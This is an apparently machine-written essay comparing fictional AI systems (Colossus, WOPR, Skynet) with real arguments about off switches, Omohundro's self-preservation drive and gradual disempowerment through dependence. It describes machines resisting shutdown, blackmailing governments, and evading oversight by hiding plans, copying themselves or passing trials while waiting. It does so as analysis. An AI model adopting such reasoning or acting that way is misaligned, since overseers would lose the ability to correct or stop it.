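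The plan's weakness is that it works only once every missile is disarmed. If crews have disarmed nine missiles out of ten, Colossus can still destroy cities with the rest. To use invented figures, if there were a thousand warheads and Colossus had a one in a thousand chance of noticing each swap, the crews would have about a 37% chance of finishing unnoticed. In the film the odds are much worse, because Colossus has made people install cameras in the silos. It watches the crews work and lets them continue, then sets off warheads in both countries as a lesson during its first broadcast to the world. The crews would have had to disarm all the missiles at once or work out of Colossus's sight.

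Probe/Search much prefers the film to the novel, but it thinks Jones handled the sabotage better. His plotters avoid every line that Colossus might tap, whereas Sargent's discuss their plan in a White House room full of telephones. The two versions differ in several other ways:

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the missiles | The president is in a hurry and Forbin has doubts | Forbin helps present Colossus proudly to the press |
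| The missile fired at Siberia | An interceptor meets it 25 miles up, but the blast still kills people below | It hits the oil complex |
| How the plotters communicate | By courier | Through Markham, but also in the Situation Room |
| Punishment for the sabotage | A Soviet missile destroys Los Angeles | Colossus explodes warheads in American and Soviet silos |
| Site of the next computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete, whose 500,000 people must leave |
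| Forbin's answer to Colossus | "Never!", though the book closes on a doubtful "Never?" | "Never!" |

### One machine or two

In the film, Guardian survives as part of a merged machine, though accounts disagree about this. When Colossus first uses its new voice, it announces that it has joined with Guardian, that the two are "one", and that they speak with "the voice of unity". SF Encyclopedia also describes them as ending up a single entity. The online essay *Colossus* instead reports that Colossus destroys Guardian shortly after the two merge their data, and takes over both arsenals. The dialogue rules this out, but the mistake is easy to make because the merged machine keeps using the Colossus logo. Guardian also continues to exist in the novel, where Colossus speaks for both computers.

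The merger of Colossus and Guardian leaves people with no machine on their side. If Colossus had destroyed Guardian instead, the Soviets would have lost their computer to an American one, and the old rivalry might have carried on in a new form. If Guardian had survived and stayed hostile to Colossus, it might even have been useful, since each machine could have defended people against the other.

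Colossus's cooperation with Guardian also explains how an American weapon came to threaten Americans. Colossus could not re-aim its missiles, which pointed at the Soviet Union, but years of mutual deterrence had left Guardian's pointed at the United States. Together, the two computers could hit either country without anyone moving a missile. The explosions in the silos show that a missile aimed abroad can also be detonated at home.

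### A deterrent turned on its owner

A threat of harm can deter the other side from acting or blackmail it into acting. Schelling called the second use "compellence". The same missile serves both purposes, as does the same reputation for being willing to fire it.

The invented figures used for the doomsday machine, a gain of 10 against a loss of 25, apply here with the roles changed. The president gains 10 by cutting Colossus off and loses 25 if it destroys a city. He refuses to reconnect it at first, presumably because he doubts that it will fire. Once the missiles are in the air, he no longer doubts it and gives in.

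The qualities he praised in his speech are now his problem. The machine feels no fear or pity, so he cannot threaten it or plead with it, and he cannot hit back at it inside its mountain. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta's *Sci-Fi Stories That Inspired Classic Sci-Fi Films* (2020) describes Colossus as taking over the theory of mutual assured destruction and using it to force peace on the world. That is right about the method, but the threat is not mutual, because Colossus has little to fear from anybody, whereas the Soviet Union had to fear American missiles in return for its own.

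Colossus's threat to kill everyone it was built to protect is easier to believe because its instructions were to prevent war, and a dead planet has no wars. It offers humanity either "the peace of plenty and content" or "the peace of unburied death", and both would satisfy the instructions as it reads them. USC ICT's *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a joking column from a University of Southern California research institute, observes that with this arsenal Colossus hardly needed its intelligence, since a single rule to bomb anyone who refused a demand would have worked as well.

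Nobody programmed Colossus to blackmail its owners. Sci-fi Interfaces connects its behaviour with what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can give a capable machine reason to seek the same things, such as better hardware and control of resources. Having more weapons and knowledge would help Colossus prevent war, and being disconnected would make that much harder. The president had assured the public that Colossus could not act without a threat, but he did not consider that it might come to see its own government as one.

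### Why the two governments could not switch off together

Neither country wants to obey a computer, so both have reason to shut the machines down together. Before the link, mistrust stood in the way. If the Americans had shut down Colossus while Guardian kept running, they would have faced a Soviet machine with none of their own, and the Soviets had the same worry. Each might have agreed to stop if it could check that the other had stopped too, but it would have been hard to tell from outside whether a computer sealed in a mountain was shut down or only waiting.

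The merger removes most of this mistrust, because Guardian no longer serves the Soviet Union, which has nothing to gain by keeping it. The governments do cooperate on the dummy triggers, but by then the plan has to succeed in both countries. If each has an 80% chance of disarming its missiles undetected, the chance that both succeed is 64%, and the merged machine can use any arsenal that is still armed to punish either country.

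The two governments also have to agree on timing while the machine they are plotting against monitors them. In the novel, Colossus orders a tap on the line between Washington and Moscow, the last line in the White House that it could not already hear. Even surrendering requires good coordination. When the governments tried to restore the link between the two computers, the Americans met the deadline but the Soviets did not, and a town was destroyed because of the delay. Sci-fi Interfaces considers the deadline unreasonable, since the Soviets said they were trying to comply.

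If the two computers had off switches, the two leaders could agree over the telephone to use them, and none of this would matter much. They had agreed to cut the link that way, but people had built the link outside the mountains and could still reach it.

### The offer of plenty

In its broadcast to the world, Colossus first tells people to obey or die. It then promises that under its authority famine, overpopulation and disease will end, and more machines will extend human knowledge. It predicts that people will come to understand its value and defend it out of self-interest, which it calls "the most enduring trait in man". It tells Forbin that in time they will even love it.

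Up to this point Colossus has relied on its walls and its missiles. Now it describes becoming entrenched because people depend on it. Its owners already experienced this dependence when they found that only Colossus could stop the missile heading for Texas. A ruler who depends on threats has to watch every silo, but if people want the machine to stay, they will do that for it.

The film ends before Colossus has fed or cured anyone, so the audience never learns whether people come to love it, as it predicts. Forbin's "Never!" is one man's answer, given minutes after the machine has killed thousands. USC ICT expects most people to agree with him about love, but grants that the machine's appeal to self-interest has "its own logic".

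Jones gave a fuller answer in two sequels. According to Hachette's summary of the second book, *The Fall of Colossus*, a Sect worships the computer as a god and hunts for traitors, while a Fellowship works in secret to destroy it. Colossus is out of action by the start of the third book, but its removal helped some Martians who want half the Earth's oxygen. In the account given in EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy*, the series ends with Colossus as humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. People need the machine again only because of the Martian invasion, so the ending is not strong evidence about such machines in general.

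Colossus also claims to have done more good than harm by killing thousands to save millions. Sci-fi Interfaces takes the claim seriously, estimating that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people in human history and comparing Colossus to an adult who snatches a toddler away from a busy road. But the claim holds only if a future war was likely and nothing gentler would have prevented it. The same post notes that the real superpowers stepped back from the brink without a dictator, and that Colossus never shows anyone the reasoning behind its forecasts. This weakens the comparison with a toddler, since Forbin was old enough to follow an explanation.

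### The missing override

Many viewers find the premise hard to believe. Sci-fi Interfaces accepts almost everything else in the film, including the merger and the murders, but questions the decision to leave out an off switch, asking, "Who thought this was a good idea?" The essay *Colossus* finds the president "bizarrely complacent". SFFWorld would expect years of testing and numerous safeguards. It says the novel leaves safeguards out because they would make Colossus vulnerable, and calls this reason "plausible, but not great".

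USC ICT gives the best defence of the premise by comparing Colossus with HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL came from a space exploration programme, and its makers included a way for an astronaut to shut down its higher functions. Colossus came from a military programme whose designers worried more about keeping people out, presumably Soviets, than about the technology itself.

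This reply is stronger than it may look, because adding more people to an override does not solve the problem. Suppose five officials had to turn keys together to use the switch. If a spy had a one in ten chance of corrupting each, the chance of corrupting all five would be one in 100,000, so the switch would be well protected against the Soviets. But if each official was available and willing nine times out of ten, the president could use the switch only 59% of the time. Colossus easily frightened the whole Soviet government, and it would need to frighten only one of these officials to keep the switch from being used.

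Still, the designers could have built an imperfect switch. A 59% chance of stopping Colossus would have been worth having after the first missile launch. The reply also gives no reason for connecting the weapons at once. In the novel, the hurry came from the president, not Forbin. The designers could have run Colossus beside the existing officers for a few years, with no missiles attached, and compared its judgements with theirs. The old deterrent would have stayed in place, so the country would have lost no credibility by waiting.

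During such a trial, with no missiles to fire, Colossus might well have demanded a link to Guardian and invented a private language. It might also have kept quiet until someone connected the missiles. It was patient enough to watch the crews fit dummy triggers without objecting, so it could probably have passed a trial.

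## WarGames and Skynet: when switching off is treated as an attack

The builders of Colossus connected its missiles without a trial. The Air Force in *WarGames* holds one, but it tests the officers who launch the missiles, not the computer that will replace them. In the opening scene, a captain and a lieutenant in an underground launch centre receive an apparently genuine order to fire. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) points out that they cannot tell whether they are facing a war, a simulation or a malfunction, and a faulty switch has just set off another alarm. The captain wants to speak to someone by telephone before he kills millions of people. He takes his hand off the key, and the lieutenant points a gun at him.

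### The case against the crews

The order was an unannounced Air Force drill, and 22% of the missile commanders failed to launch. John McKittrick, a computer specialist at NORAD (the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks), explains that the men "knew what it meant to turn the key". His remedy, as quoted by IT Brew, is "Get the men out of the loop". Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it, and McKittrick wants to drop that requirement at the last step, in the silos.

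He argues that with Soviet missiles half an hour away or less, there is no time to replace a captain who has changed his mind, and a missile left in its silo may be destroyed before it can be launched.

A 22% failure rate does little harm to deterrence. The film puts the arsenal at over a thousand missiles. If 22% of a thousand failed to launch, 780 would still fly, and an attacker who fears a thousand missiles would also fear 780. Even if a surprise attack left only 50, about 39 would launch.

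Refusals to launch matter more to a government that hopes to win. Mandel connects the film with PD-59, President Carter's directive modifying the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It called for the United States to fight "successfully so that the adversary would not achieve his war aims", and the press took this to mean that Washington thought it could win a nuclear war. Such a plan assigns each missile a role, so losing a fifth of them at random could ruin it.

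Crick (2026), in *Which games not to play*, objects that the Air Force treats the hesitation as a defect to remove and never asks whether it reflects useful judgement. The drill partly supports this objection. No attack was under way, and the captain would have learned this from the telephone call he wanted. But the crews were a poor safeguard against a false order, because 78% of them obeyed this one. Their doubts could have stopped a mistaken war only by reaching someone who could halt all the launches.

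In WarGames, General Beringer defends the crews. According to Wired's 2008 oral history of the film, the writers had met NORAD's real commander, who also wanted to keep people in charge.

### What the computer was given

The computer is called WOPR, for War Operation Plan Response, and its designer named its program Joshua after his dead son. Summaries of the film often overstate the computer's authority. Mandel writes that McKittrick proposes assigning it "strategic decisions", and one IMDb plot summary gives it "complete control" over the American arsenal.

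Before the drill, WOPR's one job is to recommend war plans. It simulates wars day and night, estimates how each side would respond to the other, counts the dead and looks for ways "to improve the score". McKittrick's reform gives it a second job, launching the missiles when the order comes.

The president still gives the launch order. When McKittrick complains about men who will not turn their keys when the computers tell them to, an official corrects him, saying that the president tells them to. McKittrick replies that the president will probably follow the computer's plan anyway. Launching also depends on people in a second way. A reader of Computational Complexity recalls that the system accepts no launch code unless the forces are at DEFCON 1, the highest of five levels of military readiness; Beringer is the one who raises the level.

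So the Air Force had the computer carry out the launch order but kept the decision to launch. But WOPR also feeds the screens in NORAD's war room, a third job that nobody discusses. When the teenager David Lightman starts what he thinks is a game, Soviet missiles appear on those screens, and WOPR keeps showing bombers and submarines that don't exist after he hangs up. The general still decides whether to respond, but he is basing that decision on a simulated attack.

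General Beringer avoids the mistake by checking the screens' report by phone. Stephen Falken, who designed the program, persuades him to wait until the first missiles should have landed. NORAD then calls the bases that the screens show as destroyed, and they answer. The captain in the opening scene had wanted to make a similar call.

### Why nobody can unplug it

After its bluff is exposed, WOPR tries to find the launch code and fire the missiles itself. Beringer tells McKittrick to unplug it. McKittrick answers that the computers in the silos would interpret the shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and "carry out their last instructions", which are to launch.

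The blogger says he would simply unplug the silo computers too. His reader points out that someone in the film has a similar idea, to disarm the missiles, but learns that there are more than a thousand and no time to reach them all. The reader would instead stand down from DEFCON 1, so that the silos would reject the code even if WOPR found it. That might have worked earlier, but a viewer on Movie Mistakes (2008) recalls that WOPR has locked the staff out by this point, so they cannot stand the missiles down.

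Garrett Gross, a security officer whom IT Brew interviewed, blames disasters of this kind on designers who have not thought enough about the worst case. The silos' designers had thought carefully about the worst case, but they took it to be a Soviet attack. The shutdown rule is a sensible second-strike design against such an attack, since an enemy would gain nothing by hitting headquarters first.

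The rule can be fairly safe if it applies only in a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that faults and repairs silence headquarters once a year, and that an enemy would destroy it once a century. Then about 99 silences in 100 are harmless, and launching each time would be mad. But at the highest alert, with an attack already on the screens, a sudden silence is much more likely to mean a bomb. The silos in *WarGames* seem to work this way, since their last instructions are dangerous only after NORAD has prepared to fire.

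But NORAD prepared to fire because of WOPR's false attack. The alert level was supposed to keep the shutdown rule from being triggered by mistake, but WOPR, the machine people now want to shut down, had raised it. The designers assumed that nothing inside headquarters would be a threat, so the rule protects WOPR even when WOPR is the danger.

A second command post might have helped. If the silos launched only when both posts fell silent, technicians could have unplugged WOPR while officers elsewhere kept sending an all-clear. But an enemy who captured the second post, or learned to imitate its signal, could then prevent a launch. Colossus's builders faced the same trade-off when they decided against an off switch.

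The Movie Mistakes viewer also noticed a possible plot hole. Near the end, WOPR overloads and burns out some circuits, which by McKittrick's account should have made the silos launch. This need not be an error, since a computer can lose a few circuits and still keep its lines open. But it does highlight how little evidence there is for the shutdown rule. Nobody in the film tests it, and the general leaves WOPR running on McKittrick's word, so the rule would protect the machine just as well if it were false.

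### A game that nobody wins

WOPR finds the launch code one character at a time. The same viewer calls this impossible because a code is either right or wrong as a whole. The code in the film has ten characters, each a letter or a digit, which allows about 3.7 quadrillion combinations. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take more than a century. The silos in the film are badly designed because the lock confirms each correct character separately, so WOPR needs at most 360 guesses.

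Falken and Lightman cannot unplug the computer or lock it out, so they try to change its mind. In dialogue reproduced by MovieQuotes (2019), Falken says he built the program to practise nuclear war safely and to let computers learn from "mistakes we couldn't afford to make". He admits that he never managed to teach it futility, or when to give up. His example is tic-tac-toe, which people stop playing because it always ends in a tie (Movie Mistakes, *Quotes from John Wood movies and TV shows*). He complains that people in the war room still believe in "acceptable losses".

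Lightman gets WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. WOPR finds the last character of the launch code, but before launching, it runs through all its plans for nuclear war, and none of them produces a winner. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play", gives up control of the missiles and offers a game of chess.

This safeguard is weaker than it looks. Tic-tac-toe has only about a quarter of a million possible games, so a computer can check every one and prove that good play leads to a draw. It can't list every way a nuclear war might go. Any prediction depends on guesses about how many missiles would work and what each government would do next, and whether anyone has won depends on how the machine scores the result.

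The table assumes, purely for illustration, that a surprise launch has a 5% chance of outright victory and otherwise ruins both sides.

| How the machine keeps score | Victory | Both sides ruined | No war | Average score for launching | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only victories count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | Launch |
| Ruin counts as a defeat | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 | Hold back |
| Ruin earns half marks, because the enemy suffers too | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | Launch |

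In the first row, the machine predicts that a nuclear war will usually have no winner, but it launches anyway because peace has no winner either. To learn Falken's lesson, it must also rate a world destroyed by war as worse than peace. Tic-tac-toe cannot teach this because a draw does the players no harm. The third row is a crude version of PD-59's reasoning, which aimed to make the adversary's losses greater than his gains.

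A machine that had learned that nuclear war has no winner might later unlearn it. If one side built a good missile defence, that side could start to win under some of the war plans, and a program that learns continually would detect the change.

The lesson could also weaken deterrence. WOPR has worked out, as a surviving president might, that firing back gains nothing. If it applies that lesson to a president's order to launch, it will fail to launch every time, whereas the crews McKittrick replaced with it failed 22% of the time.

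Still, the ending has some merit. One commenter on the blog liked that the computer is neither evil nor devoted to a cause and merely does not understand what its actions mean. A machine like that can improve by learning, whereas the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* could only do what was on its tape. But Falken had failed to teach WOPR this lesson in years of work, and it learned only after it had obtained the launch code, which is later than anyone would design a safeguard to work.

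### What Washington took from the film

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David shortly after it came out. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, was a family friend. According to Crick, who draws on a reconstruction by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan then raised the film's premise at a meeting with his national security advisers and asked whether somebody could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported back that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

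In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of telecommunications and automated information systems. Crick says the episode contributed to the directive, which seems about right. Vessey's answer implies that the weaknesses could have been found before WarGames came out, but the film prompted Reagan to ask about them.

Mandel cites research by Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organisation also asked officials whether the plot could happen. Schulte calls the reaction a "media panic". Computational Complexity says that Lightman's break-in was not a federal crime at the time, and credits the film with the legislation that made it one. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, three years after the film, which left plenty of time for other influences.

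All these measures make it harder for an outsider, like the boy with the modem, to reach a military computer. They would not have helped Beringer once WOPR was running its false attack, and they do not address whether a computer should replace launch crews or whether its owners should be able to turn it off.

### How Skynet came to be trusted

WOPR replaces people who did badly in a test. Skynet, in *Terminator 2*, gets its position because an earlier product did well. The film's account takes less than a minute. A Terminator (a humanlike machine that Skynet built and the human resistance has reprogrammed) gives it to Sarah Connor and her son John while they are driving. chenbr0, in *Пересматривая классику*, a post on a Russian Linux forum, copied out the later part of the exchange in English, and Terminator Wiki covers the earlier part. The events come in this order:

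1. Cyberdyne, a technology company, develops a new kind of processor and within three years is the largest supplier of computers to the military.
2. The Air Force fits the computers to its stealth bombers and removes the crews. The bombers then fly with "a perfect operational record".
3. Congress votes the money for Skynet.
4. Skynet starts work on 4 August 1997, and people stop making the strategic decisions.
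5. It learns at "a geometric rate" and becomes aware of itself on 29 August.
6. Its operators panic and try to shut it down.
7. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia.

Skynet uses no force until the last step. Congress could have voted no without putting any city at risk. Lawmakers had a reason to vote yes, because unmanned bombers had worked and an unmanned command system looked like an extension of the same idea.

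A perfect record does not rule out occasional failures. Suppose the bombers had flown 1,000 missions without a failure. If their true failure rate were three in a thousand, they would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record, so Congress could not confidently rule out a rate that high. That rate is excellent for a bomber, but three failures in every thousand alerts would be far too many for a system that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

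The missions were also the wrong test for Skynet. They showed that the computers could fly aeroplanes, but presumably nobody tried to shut one down in the air after it had grown much cleverer than its makers expected. Skynet was a different system, and it kept changing. It learned at a geometric rate, which means that its ability multiplied by the same factor in each period. If its ability doubled every day, then by 29 August, after 25 days, it would have been about 33 million times as capable as at the start. Five days earlier, it would have had only a thirty-second of that ability. Operators who had tested it thoroughly in mid-August would have known little about the machine they tried to turn off.

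In this version, the operators act first. The Terminator mentions no threat or disobedience by Skynet before they try to shut it down, so its awareness alone seems to frighten them. The Terminator also does not explain why the attempt fails. Skynet has no moat of radiation and no known rule about silence, but the government gave it the missiles more than three weeks earlier.

When John asks why Skynet attacks Russia, the Terminator explains that "the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies over here". Skynet wants to kill people in America, but its missiles point at Russia. Colossus solved a similar problem by joining forces with its Soviet counterpart. Skynet does not need the Russians' agreement, because it can rely on them to retaliate.

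This reverses the usual effect of deterrence. Skynet wants American cities destroyed, so the threat of Russian retaliation encourages it to attack, and the more credible the threat, the better the plan works. The Russians could have spoiled the plan by not retaliating, but they would have had to realise within minutes that the missiles came from a computer at war with its own country, and then trust that it would not fire again.

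### The shorter story in the first film

The 1984 film has no bombers, no vote and no shutdown attempt. Kyle Reese, the soldier from the future, tells Sarah about the computer in a few short sentences in a stolen car. In the fourth draft of the screenplay, dated April 1983 and posted on Movie script stuff, he describes a new and powerful defence computer that was "hooked into everything". People trusted it with the whole system, it became intelligent, and it decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Here too, people trusted the computer before it used force.

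In Reese's account, Skynet decides that Americans are as dangerous to it as Russians, but he does not say what they had done, so its attack looks unprovoked. In the sequel, Skynet attacks because people try to shut it down.

Neither narrator witnessed the start of the war. Terminator Wiki notes that Reese grew up after it, which leaves Skynet's exact motives unclear, and in the draft he says that the survivors did not know who had started it. The second account comes from the Terminator, one of Skynet's own machines. It is loyal to John by then and has no obvious reason to lie, but its information presumably came from Skynet, which might be expected to favor a version in which the humans struck first.

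### Why almost any goal favours staying on

If Skynet did attack because its operators tried to shut it down, it needed a reason to resist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a very general one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off.

The argument starts with a system that has a goal, predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that serves the goal best. A chess robot can't play while it is off, so it rates most futures in which it is off below those in which it is on. If it knows about the switch and can do something about it, keeping people away from the switch is one more way to get chess played. The robot does not have to fear death, value its own existence or bear anyone ill will. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to cure a disease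 or prevent a war.

Even a small chance of being switched off can give the robot a reason to disable the switch. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and disabling the switch would take as long as ten games. Disabling it is worthwhile if the chance that someone will use it is above 1%. Most machines are more likely than that to be retired eventually.

Omohundro called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. Some designs would weaken it. A robot whose goal covers only the current game gains little from running tomorrow, and one whose model of the world leaves out its off switch will not guard it. Designers might also give a system a goal that includes letting its owners stop it, though they would have to specify that goal correctly. A system with a reason to stay on does not necessarily have a reason to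 use violence. Firing missiles uses a lot of resources and attracts attention, so a machine might protect itself better by hiding its plans, copying itself to another computer or making itself useful.

This idea is easy to confuse with the launch rule in *WarGames*, because in both cases people dare not turn the machine off. The two behave quite differently:

| | The silos in *WarGames* | A system of the kind Omohundro describes |
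|---|---|---|
| Source of the resistance | A rule that engineers wrote | The system's own planning towards its goal |
| The power fails without warning | The missiles launch | The system stops |
| The machine discovers a plan to turn it off | Nothing happens while the line stays open | It may act before anyone reaches the switch |
| How to remove the resistance | Rewrite the rule | Change the goal, or keep the means of resistance out of reach |

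The silos in WarGames are set to launch if WOPR shuts down, whatever WOPR has decided. If someone had tripped over its power cable just after it gave up on war, while the missiles were still ready to fire, the missiles would have launched anyway. Engineers can at least find such a rule by reading the design. Nobody writes Omohundro's self-preservation drive into a program, so reading the design will not reveal it, and a test will reveal it only if the system has a chance to resist and no reason to wait for a better one.

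Some commentators think Skynet was following orders, although it looks like a case of Omohundro's drive. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* (2017) suggests that it may have reacted exactly as its builders intended, by defending against all attacks. The experts in KIRO 7's *Is Skynet coming?* (2023) likewise say that it did what it was designed to do and eliminated threats. This fits its response to the shutdown attempt, which a badly written instruction might well class as an attack.

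This explanation fits the strike on Russia less well, because a system defending the United States would not draw a nuclear attack onto it. The explanation works only if Skynet took its orders to mean that it should defend itself, whatever happened to the country. Omohundro's argument has a related problem. Staying on helps a machine only if it still has something to achieve, and a defence network can't do its job once its country is gone. Skynet must have had some goal that it could still pursue after the loss of America, but neither film makes clear what it was.

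### The argument over Skynet as an image of AI

People who work on AI have long complained about the comparison. In KIRO 7's article, Alex Champandard, who used to program AI for video games, says that films distort public perception and that there is "a strong irrational fear" of AI. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects few direct conflicts between people and very intelligent machines, which he thinks would mostly be interested in one another. He may be right about their interests, but a machine with no interest in people could still come into conflict with them over its off switch, and Omohundro's argument depends only on that conflict.

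Biddle (2026) made the complaint more sharply in September 2026, arguing in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that politicians and the technology industry are so preoccupied with rogue AI that they overlook what armed forces are doing with the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their systems broke into other companies' networks during tests, and observers concluded that computers might soon have bad intentions. A flurry of proposals followed, including a bill to require an emergency "kill switch". Biddle contrasts this with a false intelligence report that an American military analyst had produced with a language model under direct human supervision. The report nearly led to the use of force against a Chinese ship.

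Barsh's 2026 satire, *I Remember When Terminator Was Just a Movie*, uses the same films to think about the same armed forces. He finds Skynet frightening because it works. He jokes that audiences spent forty years rooting against the company that made it, and "apparently we interpreted it as a pitch deck".

Barsh and Biddle are each partly right. Barsh's joke fits steps one to four, in which officials buy a product that works and then hand more and more over to it. Biddle's complaint fits the part most people remember, in which a computer wakes up and turns on its makers. People who remember the story that way watch for the moment of awakening and see a kill switch as the natural remedy. But a switch would not have helped with the false report, because the software was not resisting anyone and the people in charge believed it. *WarGames* is a better guide to that incident, since its general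 nearly goes to war over something a computer has put on his screen. Still, Biddle does not show that the fear of rogue systems is mistaken. The break-ins he mentions happened, and a government can worry about more than one danger.

The image also appears in professional arguments about nuclear weapons. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which proposes an automated American system for responding to a nuclear attack, concedes at the start that readers will think of the doomsday machine, WOPR and Skynet. It answers that what those films imagined is "quickly becoming reality". A reply in War on the Rocks put Skynet in its headline, but its case against the proposal depended on whether new Russian weapons had changed the strategic balance. It argued, for example, that the Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile and so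 does not give a president less time to decide.

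## The rival account: machines kept because people rely on them

Congress gave Skynet its missiles because earlier computers had flown bombers well. Up to that point the machine had gained power only by being useful, and writers were worrying about that kind of power long before anyone built a computer or a nuclear weapon. They thought entrenchment by dependence could make a machine impossible to remove. People would no longer be able to manage well without it, so it would need no vault, tamper trigger or threat to protect it.

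### Butler's servants and Forster's Machine

Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has banned complicated machinery. The narrator translates the treatise that led to the ban, "The Book of the Machines". Its author fears no existing machine, but he is alarmed by how fast machines improve compared with animals and plants. To the objection that machines are servants and that people scrap any that fail to serve, he replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He argues that machines "serve that they may rule", because people who look after and improve their machines prosper, while people who neglect them or use inferior ones suffer.

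To show how far this dependence has gone, he imagines that every machine vanishes at once, down to the last knife and rag of clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics. He thinks humanity would die out within six weeks. He concludes that it is too late to destroy all machines, but that his readers should quickly destroy as many as they can spare, since delay will only make it more painful.

Imagining the loss of every tool, and of the knowledge needed to make more, shows only that people depend on tools in general. It does not show that they depend on any particular machine, or that they could not give machines up one by one. The Erewhonians do give up most of their machines, after a civil war said to have killed half the population, and five centuries later they are thoroughly used to living without them. So even in the novel, people can give up machines they depend on, though doing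 so causes terrible harm.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. At first they can visit the surface with respirators, but the authorities abolish these because respectable people no longer see any point in going. A few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, but they soon find that they can compile a lecture on the sea from other lectures. Hardly anyone notices that the society has given up its only fallback if the Machine fails.

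Knowledge of the Machine disappears in a similar way. The better each worker knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When faults appear in the music, the artificial fruit and the bath water, people complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, then get used to them. The Committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. People could live with the breakdowns if they could still mend the Machine, but they have left the mending to it as well. Eventually its communications fail worldwide, the light and air go, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels.

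Nobody in Forster's story is fighting to switch the Machine off, and most people worship it, much as the Sect worships Colossus in Jones's sequel. But Forster explains the Machine's hold on people by coercion as well as usefulness. Its rulers expel dissenters to the surface, which everyone believes means death, and when a young man, Kuno, gets out, the worm-like repair tubes drag him back. Kuno has seen people living on the surface, so the belief that keeps everyone inside is false. No one had checked it, just as no one in *WarGames* tested the claim that the silos would fire if WOPR lost power.

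### Indispensable, though not needed at first

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was startled that users credited it with empathy, and he became a critic of his own field. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues, in a passage reproduced in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008), that once people have integrated a computer thoroughly enough into a structure, they cannot remove it "without fatally impairing the whole structure". Weizenbaum admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but he thought it worth stating because it reminds people that installing a computer may be "an irreversible commitment".

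He also argued, as a matter of history rather than tautology, that post-war society did not need computers to survive. In his account, American government, business and industry embraced them uncritically, and computers then helped reshape society into a form that could not survive without them. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already mocked essays claiming that the social order would have collapsed without the computer revolution.

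Weizenbaum thought that computers had often saved institutions from having to change, and banking was one of his examples. Suppose a bank in the 1950s was struggling to process its paper cheques. It could have changed how it did business, but it bought a computer and carried on much as before. The number of transactions then grew until clerks could not have handled them, however many the bank hired. Its managers could then truthfully say that they could not do without computers, but this would not show that the bank had needed to buy one originally.

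Kevin Kelly, then editor-at-large of Wired, answered Weizenbaum in *The Machine That Made Us*. He replaced "computer" with "printing" in Weizenbaum's passage and found that it read just as well. Printing also reshaped institutions until they could not do without it, and few people wish it undone. Kelly concluded that a technology isn't worrying just because it is indispensable and irreversible. He is right about that, but a country that depends on a single system to make its decisions has no alternative if the system starts deciding badly. With printing, people decide what to print, and there are many presses with many owners, so a country can close one and take the work to another.

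Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs, made a bleaker version of the argument. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in an essay for Wired (2000). The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, when Joy was mainly worried about technologies that could copy themselves destructively.

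In Kaczynski's passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Society grows more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions needed to keep it running. By then they have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions". They cannot switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

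This goes further than Weizenbaum. The bank could shrink its business and hire clerks again, but Kaczynski's society relies on decisions that no number of clerks could make. However, Kaczynski treats "the machines" as a single block that people must keep or switch off all together. He also needs to explain why nobody turns back earlier, when switching off would be disruptive but not suicidal. One possible reason is that nothing alarms people. *The Future Does Not Compute* argues that a nuclear bomb might shock leaders into acting sensibly, but that the computer, "burrowing painlessly into every social institution", leaves people "dangerously unalarmed".

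### When institutions stop needing people

Machines may also be kept because anyone who gives them up loses out to those who do not. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that let AI systems decide, and that states will fear falling behind other states. It also argues that employers and workers will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, making the machines more necessary when they arrive. None of this requires "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems".

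The paper's most original point is that institutions also depend on people. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. Businesses have needed people as workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour comes to about 60% of national output, and consumer spending to about 70%. Rulers whose states live on oil revenue instead of taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens, and many more governments might be in that position if AI systems did most of the work. According to Butler's treatise, machines needed people as much as people needed machines. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people still need the machines, but the machines and the institutions that use them can do without people.

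They also doubt that one institution could protect people from another. For example, a state might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

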